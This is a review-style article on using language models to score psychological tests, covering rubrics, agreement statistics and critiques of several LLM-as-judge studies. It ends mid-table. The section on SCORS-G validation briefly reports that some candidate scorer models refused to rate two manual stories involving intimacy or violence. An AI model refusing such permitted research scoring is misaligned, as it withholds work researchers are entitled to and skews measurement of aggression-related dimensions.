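# Language Models as Scorers of Psychological Tests: Reliability and Bias

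## What does it mean for a language model to score a psychological test?

In automated scoring of a psychological test, a computer program, rather than a trained person, decides how many points an answer earns. In recent years the program has often been a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers use these models to score answers written by people and by other language models, because they now give models many of the tests of personality, creativity and social understanding that psychologists designed for people.

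The Strange Stories, which the psychologist Francesca Happé introduced in 1994, show what the task involves. They test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. In one story, a girl called Helen has hoped all year for a rabbit. At Christmas she unwraps a big box and finds a set of encyclopedias, which she does not want, but she tells her parents that the present is lovely. The test-taker has to explain why she says this. *Revisiting the Strange Stories* (White, Hill and colleagues, 2009) prints the rubric, the written rules for scoring answers. An answer earns 2 points if it refers to a white lie or to sparing the parents' feelings. It earns 1 point if it mentions only a trait ("she's a nice girl"), a motive that leaves out the parents' feelings ("so they won't shout at her") or half an explanation ("she's lying"). An answer that gets the facts wrong,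 such as by saying that Helen likes the present, earns 0.

A personality questionnaire needs no such rules. The test-taker ticks a number from 1 to 5 beside a statement such as "I am talkative", and a lookup table converts the ticks into points, reversing the numbers for statements with the opposite meaning. Two people using the same table will get different scores only if one makes a mistake. Part of a Strange Story can be scored this way too. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, first asked whether what the girl says is true. The right answer is "no", which a one-line program could mark. They then asked why she says it, and two expert raters had to settle on a score from 0 to 2 for that answer.

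A list of acceptable answers isn't enough to score the "why" question. "She's lying" earns 1 point and "it's a white lie" earns 2, but "she didn't want her mum to be sad" also deserves 2, though it shares almost no wording with the rubric. *ToM Stories*, a scoring sheet from Britain's Twins Early Development Study (TEDS), pairs the rules with answers that real children gave. In one story, a woman who loves her kittens tells a hesitant buyer that she will have to drown them if nobody takes them. One sixteen-year-old explained, "So the girl will buy the kitten", which earned 1 point because it gives the woman's aim but not her method. Another added that the buyer would "feel sorry for them" and earned 2.

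Even a careful rubric can leave an answer's score unclear, and two rubrics can score the same answer differently. In a story about two brothers, Jim looks for his stolen paddle in the cupboard because Simon, who always lies, has told him it is under the bed. On the TEDS sheet, the answer that the cupboard was one of two places left to look appears under both 1 point and 0 points. The answer that Simon is a big liar earns 2 points under the TEDS rules but only 1 under those of White and colleagues, who give 2 only if the answer also explains what his lying implies about where Jim looks. A score of 1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rubric was used and who or what applied it.

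### Respondent, scorer and human rater

The respondent is the person or model that answers the test. The scorer is the language model that assigns the scores, which the wider literature calls an LLM judge. A human rater is a trained person who scores the same answers for comparison. The rater's training matters to this comparison. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

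A language model can score answers from people or from other models. Scoring people's answers is a job that humans have done for decades, so the model's scores can be checked against existing human scores for old answers. When the answers come from a model, the scorer may be a closely related model from the same company. Van Duijn and colleagues gave the same stories to eleven models and a group of children, and people scored all the answers. *CoMMET* (2026), a theory-of-mind test with text and pictures, used models as both respondents and scorers. The respondents included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, the scorers were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, and human experts rated answers on which the scorers had disagreed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also used both a panel of model scorers and human raters to judge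 how boldly, deferentially or guardedly 25 models behaved.

Researchers automate scoring because human scoring is slow and expensive, and the number of answers grows quickly. In *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German*, Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues asked 1,272 school students one question, why a classroom might be 4°C warmer today than nineteen years ago, and received 18,653 answers. Forty raters each scored about 1,569 answers for $30 in an estimated two and a half hours, or less than six seconds per answer. A second question would have meant another round of raters. When the respondents are models, there can be even more answers to score, since a researcher can give a model the same story in dozens of wordings without recruiting anyone.

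The idea is much older than language models. Around 1970, Paulus and colleagues derived formulas that predicted human scores on the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking from features such as the number of words in a response and their average length. Forthmann and Doebler (2025), in *Fifty years later and still working*, retested the approach and found that these crude features still predicted the creative quality of responses well. They did better than semantic distance, a much newer technique that measures how far an answer's meaning is from the prompt's.

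### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far scores stay the same when the scorer, the wording or the occasion changes. Validity is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended trait or ability. Scoring an answer by its word count is almost perfectly reliable, because anyone who counts the words twice will get the same number. The case for its validity is weaker, even where word count predicts human ratings, because a respondent who knew the formula could raise the score by padding the answer.

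Language models can produce the same combination in a form that is harder to spot. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different degrees of ADHD, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, rated the resulting narratives. The three scorers agreed closely. The researchers warned that such agreement may come from shared biases, so they also compared the ratings with those of human experts.

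Agreement with human raters is stronger evidence than agreement among models, but a scorer that matches human ratings also reproduces any errors in them. The human ratings for the Strange Stories have some support. Two human raters agreed well, and White and colleagues found that children with autism who had failed other theory-of-mind tests did worst, relative to a control group, on the stories about mental states. Because this evidence comes from children, it does not show that the scores are valid when a language model takes the test, even if the scorer matches human raters exactly.

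### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand and often flattering. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers as pass or fail:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Rater A: fail | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers out of 100. But each of them passes 90% of the answers, and two raters who handed out passes blindly at that rate would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone yields 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

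κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreements. These raters disagree on 10% of answers, a little over half the 18% that would be expected by chance. But of the ten answers that rater A fails, rater B fails only five, so a researcher who wants to know where a respondent fails would learn very little from the 90% agreement.

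Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on the mix of respondents. If the same two raters had both passed 45 answers, both failed 45 and split the other ten evenly, they would again agree on 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa 0.80. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that kappa can fall close to 0 at 85% agreement when nearly all cases are alike. This is a concern for any test that most respondents pass, as healthy adults do with the Strange Stories. The full table of passes and fails gives both statistics, but converting one into the other requires the pass rates. Studies often report only one of the two statistics. In the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), thirteen studies contributed an agreement rate and ten a kappa. For scores of 0, 1 and 2, researchers can also use a weighted kappa, which treats a gap of two points as worse than a gap of one.

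For numerical scores, such as a total over eight stories, researchers more often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest, here the variance between respondents, divided by the total variance. Each score is the sum of a general average, the respondent's deviation from it, the rater's habitual harshness or leniency, and noise. The absolute-agreement ICC counts differences in rater severity as part of the total variance, while the consistency ICC leaves them out.

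The remaining three measures are simpler. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and a rank correlation measures only how similarly they order the respondents. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between two scores, regardless of which is higher.

These measures can contradict one another completely. Say that a human rater gives five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points on a seven-point scale, and that a scorer adds one point to each and gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6:

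| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 |
| Consistency ICC | 1.00 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.83 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 point |
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Kappa | −0.19 |

Every score is wrong, yet the correlation is perfect. The error lowers the absolute-agreement ICC, but only to 0.83, which many journals would still count as good. The ICC stays this high because the five answers differ so much that one extra point is small compared with the spread. With only the three middle answers, it drops to 0.67. Liljequist and colleagues therefore advise computing both versions of the ICC and treating a gap between them as a sign of systematic error. The dependence on spread also explains why *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* warns that its agreement figures hold only for its samples,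 which were deliberately picked from across the range of scores. Small samples add further uncertainty. The comparison with human experts in *Stable Personas* gave an ICC of 0.95, but it rested on 20 narratives, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99.

Correlation and agreement also differ in practice. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on checking answers against a reference solution. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also had a kappa in line with the agreement among the human raters.

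Whether a constant error does harm depends on how the scores are used. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, found that three model scorers gave on average 0.21 points less than human raters, and concluded that an offset of this kind leaves the ranking of the tested models unchanged. That is true if the offset is the same for every respondent, but an average cannot show that. The mean absolute error was 0.69 points, so most of the error was not a uniform shift. Psychologists also seldom want only a ranking. They compare a score with a cut-off or with the scores of a human group. For example, if people scored children's answers to a theory-of-mind test and a lenient model scored language models' answers, the leniency would make the language models appear to have better theory of mind than the children.

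### Direct scoring and pairwise comparison

The practice of using language models as judges took its present form in 2023, in chatbot testing rather than psychology. Developers wanted to know which chatbot gave better answers to open-ended questions, but collecting human votes was slow and costly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which expanded the team's earlier blog post, was the first systematic study of using a language model instead. It named the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and used GPT-4, now long out of date, as the main judge.

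Much of that work used pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Most psychological tests instead require direct scoring, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading, where the judge rates one answer at a time on a scale. On the rabbit story, a score of 2 means a complete explanation, regardless of who else took the test, whereas the better of two answers may still deserve 0. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the same argument for grading mathematics against a rubric. Direct scoring also takes fewer judgements in large studies, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of respondents. Comparing one answer from each of the 1,272 students in the classroom study with every other would take 808,356 judgements. However, direct scoring can miss small differences between answers, and Zheng and colleagues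 expected its scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

Researchers first measured many of the known biases in pairwise comparisons, and those results may not carry over to direct scoring. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how far they do. They took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one a judge ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which later releases have replaced. The rewriting reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases in pairwise comparison and in 9% under direct scoring. A pairwise study can therefore show that a bias exists, but it is a poor guide to how far that bias would move a score on a scale from 0 to 2.

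## How does one model score another model's test answers?

A program puts a test question to the respondent and stores the reply. It then sends the question, the reply and some form of rubric to the scorer, and extracts a number from the scorer's output. The published studies follow this outline and use direct scoring, but they differ in the details. Some scorers read a single answer and return only a number, while others read several answers together and write an analysis first. Some researchers compared the scores with those of human raters, while others checked only that two models agreed.

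### One answer, one number

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave nine language models thirteen sets of psychological questions. Ten of the sets had fixed options or rating scales, so a script could mark them. Those that needed a scorer included van Duijn and colleagues' version of the Strange Stories and five everyday scenarios, one for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

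In the agreeableness scenario, a housemate has repainted the respondent's bedroom without asking, because she had paint left over from her own. The respondent, a language model, has to describe how it would feel and what it would do. Li and colleagues forbade replies that began with "As an AI language model", so the models had to answer as if the situation could happen to them.

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, both now long out of date, then each rated every reply. They received the scenario, the reply, and the trait's name and description, and had to return a single number from 1 ("strongly misaligned" with the trait) to 5 ("strongly aligned"), without an explanation. The respondent's score was the average of the two numbers. Calling the new paint "a lovely surprise" earned a 5 for agreeableness, and demanding that the housemate pay for a repaint earned a 1.

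Those two replies came from models that Li and colleagues had told to play an agreeable or a disagreeable person. Without such instructions, the replies were much more alike. All nine models scored 5.0 for conscientiousness, so that scenario did not distinguish between them. Some scores also clashed with the models' questionnaire answers. Mixtral 8x7B rated itself 2.14 out of 5 for extraversion, but its reply to a scenario about a party full of strangers scored 4.0 according to the paper's results table and 5 according to the paper's text. One scenario per trait is too few to tell whether such a gap comes from the model, the scenario or the scorers.

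To test the reliability of the scores, Li and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa between the two scorers. They squared each gap, so that a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the scorers) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.86, which means that the squared gaps between the two raters' scores were 14% as large as chance would produce. For the replies of individual models, it ranged from 0.67 to 1.0. The overall figure seems to pool ordinary replies with role-played ones, many of which lie at the ends of the scale, where it is easier for raters to agree. A bigger problem is that both raters are language models, which may share biases, so the 0.86 does not show whether a psychologist would give the same scores.

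The procedure for the Strange Stories was similar. In one story, Jan breaks his mother's favourite vase and tells her that the dog did it. The scorer received the question (why does Jan say this?), a reference answer (to avoid taking responsibility) and the respondent's reply. It returned 0 for an incorrect understanding, 1 for a partial one and 2 for a full one. This rubric is much less detailed than White and colleagues' rubric. The printed prompt has no slot for the story, although the question slot may have held both the story and the question.

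Li and colleagues had too few stories for a stable kappa, so they devised an "agreement rate" that gives full credit when the scorers match, half credit when they differ by one point and none when they differ by two. The rate was between 86% and 100% for every respondent. The exact values are consistent with seven answers per model. For example, the rate is 92.86% if the scorers differ by one point on one of seven answers. Nearly all the answers earned full marks, which left little room for disagreement. Li and colleagues also replaced the human raters used by van Duijn and colleagues with two models, but made no comparison to show whether this changed the scores.

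### Interviews instead of questionnaires

Several answers may bear on the same trait, which scoring them one at a time does not take into account. In *InCharacter*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) had the scorer consider them together. They tested role-playing agents, which are chatbots set up to talk like a particular character. The 32 characters included Zhong Li from the video game *Genshin Impact* and Hermione Granger. Most of the agents ran on GPT-3.5, with a description of the character and samples of the character's dialogue.

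Ordinary questionnaires work poorly for such agents. An agent playing a rebellious character may refuse to fill one in, and an agent that does answer may pick a number that contradicts the way it talks. In the paper's illustration, the Zhong Li agent strongly disagrees that it values artistic experiences, but speaks warmly about art when an interviewer asks the same thing as an open question.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues used a language model to turn the items of 14 psychological scales into interview questions, and checked its rewrites. The item "Values artistic, aesthetic experiences", for example, became a question about whether the character values such experiences. They asked each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

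The researchers tried two main ways of scoring the replies. In option conversion, the scorer reads a reply and picks the number from 1 to 5 that the character would have ticked on the questionnaire. The questionnaire's own key then turns these numbers into a trait score, with equal weight for every item. The researchers also tried a variant that labels the options with trait words, such as "introverted" and "extroverted", instead of "disagree" and "agree". In expert rating, the scorer receives a description of the trait and reads the relevant replies all together, or three or four at a time. It then writes a short analysis and assigns the trait score itself. It can therefore give more weight to a revealing reply than to an evasive one, but the weighting follows no fixed rule that a reader could inspect.

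To check the scorers, they labelled 100 cases by hand for each method, using replies to the Big Five questions. These are the results for a GPT-4 version from November 2023, which newer models have since replaced:

| Scoring method | Less than 1 point from the human label | Exactly 1 point away | More than 1 point away | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option conversion | 57 | 28 | 15 | 0.60 |
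| Option conversion with trait words | 70 | 24 | 6 | 0.85 |
| Expert rating in batches | 82 | 14 | 4 | 0.93 |

The first column of counts favours expert rating, which can produce fractions. A rating of 3.2 against a human label of 4 falls in that column, whereas a converted option has to match the label exactly. The correlations do not depend on this cut-off, and they rank the methods in the same order. Most of the serious errors in expert rating occurred where an agent had contradicted itself. The check is small, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. But it compares the scorer with people on answers that the tested models gave, and Li and colleagues have no comparable check.

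*InCharacter* is better known for comparing the agents' scores with the personalities that people perceive in the characters. Fans vote on the traits of fictional characters on a website called the Personality Database. Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted a character as high on a trait if more than 60% of the votes were for high and as low if fewer than 40% were, and left out the cases in between. They then checked whether the agent's score fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint. With expert rating by GPT-4, the scores matched 76.6% of the labels on the Big Five Inventory and 80.7% on 16Personalities, a popular online test that sorts people into types. When the same agents filled in the questionnaires themselves, the figures were 63.3% and 65.6%. Human annotators supplied the labels for the other twelve scales. Across all 14, with GPT-3.5 as the scorer, the average was 78.9%.

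A coin toss would match half the labels, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. GPT-4's ratings matched a character's whole Big Five profile in only 31% of cases. The human labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed with an average kappa of only 0.61 across the 14 scales.

More importantly, this comparison tests both the agent and the scorer. The fans' labels describe Hermione Granger, but the scorer rates a chatbot's imitation of her. If the imitation is poor, an accurate scorer will disagree with the fans. A scorer that recognises the character could also agree with the fans by recalling her reputation and ignoring the replies. Wang, Xiao and colleagues replaced the characters' names to prevent this, but a reply that mentions Liyue, Zhong Li's fictional homeland, still identifies him.

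The comparison does show how much the scoring method matters. On the Big Five Inventory, when GPT-4 converted the answers to open questions into the test's response options, the results matched 64.3% of the labels, barely more than the questionnaire did. Expert rating of the same interviews raised the figure by 12 percentage points. On 16Personalities, option conversion already reached 75.5%, so most of the gain there came from the open questions.

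### Stories about ambiguous pictures

Answers to the Thematic Apperception Test, which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan introduced in the 1930s, are much less obviously connected to a trait than answers to an interview question about art. The test-taker sees a picture of an ambiguous scene and tells a story about what led up to the moment, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. The idea is that people put their own motives and conflicts into the story. The original test had no standard scoring system, but psychologists have since developed several. One is the Social Cognition and Object Relations Scale – Global Rating Method (SCORS-G), in which a rater gives each story eight ratings from 1 to 7. Higher ratings indicate a more mature or better adjusted way of seeing oneself and other people.

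Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, gave seven of the original pictures to 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. They used three wordings of the instructions and repeated each combination of picture and wording three times. Each model therefore wrote 63 stories, each in a new conversation, for a total of 945.

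Four models then scored the stories. Each scorer received the story, the picture and the SCORS-G framework, and rated all eight dimensions. It did this three times for every story, and the researchers averaged the twelve sets of ratings. That comes to 11,340 rounds of scoring, which explains why they did not hire psychologists for the job. The average scores across the 15 models fell into three bands:

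| SCORS-G dimension | What it rates | Band of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of social causality | Insight into why people act as they do | 6.23–6.36 |
| Complexity of representations | Depth in the portrayal of people | 6.23–6.36 |
| Identity and coherence of self | A clear and consistent sense of self | 6.23–6.36 |
| Affective quality | Emotional tone in the portrayal of people | 5.96–5.98 |
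| Emotional investment in relationships | How much relationships matter | 5.96–5.98 |
| Emotional investment in moral standards | Commitment to values | 4.92–5.54 |
| Self-esteem | Self-worth and confidence | 4.92–5.54 |
| Experience and management of aggressive impulses | How characters express and control aggression | 4.92–5.54 |

The four scorers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. Dzega and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how they chose them. According to their methods section, they searched for the group of models whose ratings agreed best with one another. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance and works for any number of raters. A group needed at least three models from at least two families, with equal numbers from each family. They reasoned that every rating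 is a noisy estimate of a true score, so accurate scorers should agree more than inaccurate ones. According to the results section, however, they chose these four models for agreeing best with human experts.

It matters which account is right. Choosing models that agree with each other keeps the human ratings as an independent test, but it can also select models that make the same mistakes. Choosing models that agree with the experts avoids that problem, but it uses the same human ratings to select the scorers and to measure their quality, so the reported agreement would probably be somewhat too high.

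### Checking the scorers against a manual

The human ratings came from the SCORS-G scoring guidelines, which contain 92 example stories, each with an average rating from two to eight trained raters. Dzega and colleagues dropped two of the stories because some candidate scorers refused to rate them, apparently over physical intimacy and possible violence. Dropping two stories out of 92 will not change the averages much, but such refusals remove the kind of material that a scale's aggression dimension is meant to measure.

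On the remaining 90 stories, the four scorers had mean absolute errors of 0.59 to 0.66 points and rank correlations with the experts of 0.60 to 0.68. Dzega and colleagues call the scorers' interpretations "highly consistent with those of human experts".

That description has some merit. An error of about 0.6 on a seven-point scale seems small, and the experts do not agree perfectly either. The guidelines required an intraclass correlation above 0.6 from their raters. If the published averages had a reliability of only 0.6, even a perfect scorer could reach a correlation of only about √0.6 ≈ 0.77 with them. The true ceiling is probably higher, though, because the average of several raters is usually more reliable than a single rater.

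But a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.68 leaves a great deal of disagreement. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the scorer and the experts will put about 71% to 75% of pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50% for guessing. The mean absolute error is hard to judge without knowing how widely the experts' ratings vary. A scorer that gave every story the experts' average rating would be off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, so if the experts' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.75, that scorer would also have an error of 0.6.

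"Moderate agreement" would be a fairer summary. "Highly consistent" fits a different result in the study, the correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 between a scorer's repeated ratings of the same stories.

The check is also limited because it used only stories told by people. Its 90 examples came from guidelines that date from 2011, before the 15 tested models existed. Models write fluent, well-organised prose, and their stories averaged more than 6 out of 7 on three of the eight dimensions. The check therefore cannot show whether the scorers can tell a good machine-written story from a very good one, or whether they mistake polish for psychological maturity. Dzega and colleagues rightly say that experts could not practically rate all the generated stories, but experts could have rated 90 of them, as many as the guidelines supplied.

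This uncertainty also affects the comparison of models. GPT-5 had the highest overall average, 6.7, and Llama 3.2 90B the lowest, 5.1. Even with an error of 0.6 on a single story, a difference between averages over 63 stories can still be meaningful, because random errors largely cancel out. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, such as the higher scores that would result if the scorers favoured a certain style of writing. All four scorers were also respondents, so they may have favoured their own stories. Dzega and colleagues cite the narrow confidence intervals around the averages as a sign that the differences are stable, but repeated ratings by the same four scorers cannot reveal a bias they share.

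They also write that newer and larger models "consistently" did better within each family, but their figures include exceptions. GPT-4.1 scored 5.8, below the smaller, older GPT-4o mini at 5.9, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6.0, below its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 6.2. The researchers suggest that scores on aggression were low because training teaches models to avoid hostile content, but they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish avoidance from inability. It is also unclear whether the scale describes anything in a language model.

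An earlier study shows that the absolute level of these scores means little. In *AI Through the Human Lens*, Kundu and Goswami (2025) gave 30 of the test's pictures to GPT-4o and QvQ 72B and also used SCORS-G. Most of the stories' ratings were between 3 and 5, whereas GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, averaged 5.9 in the study by Dzega and colleagues. The pictures, prompts and scoring arrangements differed, so this gap doesn't show that the smaller model has a healthier personality. Kundu and Goswami also had Llama 3.1 405B mark signs of anxiety and other psychological themes in the stories, and OpenAI's o1 combined the results into a "psychological report". Their human survey covered moral judgements, not the stories.

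### Interpretation and diagnosis as separate steps

Models may also have seen the original pictures in training, along with the standard interpretations. In *GenPT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed one of the old cards to Google's Gemini, which named the test, gave the card's number and listed common interpretations. They therefore used image generators to make 28 new scenes and 13 new inkblots, and added 97 unfinished sentences. Psychologists and art experts reviewed the material.

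The respondents were models playing assigned roles. Fifteen roles were anime characters with personality labels from the Personality Database, and another fifteen were counselling clients whose profiles had labels for depression and suicide risk on a scale from 0 to 3. Each respondent told stories about eight scenes, described ten inkblots and completed twenty sentences.

A model acting as "interpreter" then turned the answers into numbers. For the stories, it gave whole-number SCORS-G ratings and cited evidence from the text for each. For the inkblots, it counted 22 features, such as human movement or aggressive content, and fixed formulas converted the counts into four scores. It rated each completed sentence from 0 (very well adjusted) to 6 (severely conflicted). Finally, a "diagnostician" used these numbers and the interpreter's explanations to estimate the person's traits or level of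 risk. The same model filled both roles, with different instructions. Wang, Wu and colleagues ran the procedure with three small models: Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning and Intern-S1-mini.

This division lets a researcher who doubts a diagnosis look up the ratings and quotations behind it. It also allows mistakes to accumulate, because the diagnostician works from the interpreter's output without the original stories and so cannot detect when the interpreter has misread one.

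Two of the scoring instructions could cause such mistakes. If a story contains no evidence on a dimension, the interpreter has to rate that dimension 4, which is also the rating for adequate functioning. A story that never mentions aggression therefore gets the same aggression score as one whose hero handles it adequately. The interpreter must also avoid giving consecutive dimensions the same rating unless the evidence is identical. This rule may prevent careless runs of 4s, but it could also create differences that the story does not support.

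Human ratings could have shown how often this happens, and Wang, Wu and colleagues collected some. A licensed counsellor and three psychology graduate students scored the respondents' answers with SCORS-G and related systems, and the paper calls the resulting labels a "gold standard" for evaluating the method. But it gives no figure for the agreement between these experts and the interpreter. What it does report is how often the final diagnosis matched the label in the respondent's profile. With fifteen people per task, the published percentages for the two risks correspond to these counts:

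| Method | Depression: correct out of 15 | Suicide risk: correct out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report questionnaire | 2 | 3 |
| GenPT with Qwen3-8B | 3 | 6 |
| GenPT with Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 6 | 4 |
| GenPT with Intern-S1-mini | 6 | 1 |
| Expected from blind guessing among four levels | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that their method has an advantage on mental-health risks whichever model does the scoring. The counts are too small to support this. The best results exceed blind guessing by about two people, and with Intern-S1-mini the method did worse than the questionnaire on suicide risk. The questionnaire did better than all three versions of the method on the personality tasks.

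The stability results are another reason for doubt. Wang, Wu and colleagues repeated the tests after telling the respondents that they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. The questionnaires' risk levels stayed fairly close to those from the neutral setting, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.79. GenPT's kappas ranged from −0.42 to 0.05, so its two sets of diagnoses agreed no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the small sample and stress that GenPT's answers did not drift consistently towards looking healthy, as the questionnaire's did on suicide risk. But random output would not drift consistently either. The respondents produced new answers in each setting, so the noise may come from them as well as from the scorer, and only a comparison with the experts' ratings could separate the two.

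The table below shows what each study compared with human judgement. Only *InCharacter* reports how closely its scorer matched human judgement of the tested models' answers.

| Study | Respondents and test | Scorers | Human check of the scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 9 models; Big Five scenarios and Strange Stories | GPT-4, Llama 3 70B | None | Kappa of 0.86 between the two scorers on the scenarios |
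| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | Agents playing 32 characters; interviews based on 14 scales | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro | 100 hand-labelled cases per method | GPT-4 expert rating: correlation of 0.93, 4 cases more than 1 point off |
| Dzega and colleagues | 15 models; stories about 7 pictures | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | 90 stories from the scoring guidelines | Mean absolute error of 0.59–0.66, rank correlation of 0.60–0.68 |
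| Kundu and Goswami | GPT-4o, QvQ 72B; stories about 30 pictures | Llama 3.1 405B, with a report by o1 | None for the stories | Ratings mostly from 3 to 5 |
| Wang, Wu and colleagues | Models playing 30 people; new pictures, inkblots and sentences | Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, Intern-S1-mini | Expert labels, but no agreement figure | 1 to 6 of 15 risk levels correct |

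## How closely do model scorers agree with human raters?

Most of the evidence on how accurately language models score tests comes from tests that people took. The published figures range from correlations above 0.95 to an intraclass correlation of 0.50. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people agree when they score the same answers. If two trained raters correlate at only 0.60, a model that correlates at 0.60 with either of them agrees with that rater as closely as the other rater does.

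### Trained coders and fine-tuned models

Wang, Dsouza and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Scoring of an Open-Response Measure of Advanced Mind-Reading*, gave ten stories to 1,733 people aged 13 to 30. People aged 17 or 18 had written the stories from their own experience, and each writer's interpretation of the characters' thoughts determined which answers counted as correct. In one story, the writer walks through a Halloween attraction with her fingers in her ears because she can't bear the noise. An actor playing a ferryman gives her a packet of earplugs without breaking character. Participants are asked why she appreciated that he stayed in character. An answer passes if it recognises that he helped her without drawing attention to her needs, but fails if it mentions only that he kept the illusion going.

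GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since replaced, received the story, question, rubric and answer, and scored the answer 0 or 1. It matched the human coders on 89.4% of answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 50 human-scored answers per story, and agreement rose to 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.83.

The kappa matters because the stories differed greatly in difficulty. A scorer that always gave each story's more common result would be right about 64% of the time on average. On the hardest story, which only 16% of participants passed, failing everyone would be right 84% of the time. GPT-4o was right on 87.3% of answers to that story before fine-tuning and 94.8% afterwards.

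Much smaller models did almost as well. For each story, Wang, Dsouza and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on about 1,400 scored answers. The larger version of RoBERTa agreed with the human coders on 92.0% of new answers, although it was never given the story, the question or the rubric. A program can therefore predict human scores from the wording of the answers alone when it has been trained on the same question, so high agreement after such training doesn't show that a scorer applies the rubric. A copy trained on one story is also of no use for another.

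The researchers also conclude that the fine-tuned GPT-4o did better than some trained coders. All four coders had reached a kappa above 0.7 with the lead coder during training, but spot checks later showed that two of them had drifted from the rubric on certain stories. GPT-4o rescored those answers, and the lead coder settled disagreements between the model and the human coder. In six of nine comparisons, the lead coder agreed more with GPT-4o than with the human coder. GPT-4o's advantage was largest on the eighth story, where its kappa was 0.93 and the coder's was 0.58. On the fifth story, the same coder did better, with a kappa of 0.97 compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o.

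This comparison is a weak test of whether the model beats a trained person, because the researchers ran it only where they already knew the person had gone wrong. The kappas probably cover all the rescored answers and count an answer as correctly scored whenever the model and the coder agreed, which would make both look more accurate. According to the paper, the kappas cover only answers on which the two disagreed, but the lead coder can side with only one scorer on a pass-or-fail answer, so both kappas could not then be high. The comparison does support the more modest use of a model to help researchers find and correct drift among human coders.

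Lyu, Combs and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire*, studied ratings on a scale instead of pass-or-fail scores. The questionnaire describes fifteen unpleasant situations, such as hearing a group of teenagers laugh as you walk past. Test-takers explain why the other people acted as they did and how they themselves would respond. Raters score the first answer for hostility and the second for aggression.

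The answers came from 85 adults with traumatic brain injury and 85 without. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, already an old model by then, on the answers of half the participants and tested it on the other 86. They averaged each person's scores over the fifteen situations and correlated the model's averages with the mean of two human raters:

| Correlation | Hostility | Aggression |
|---|---|---|
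| One human rater with the other | 0.88 | 0.93 |
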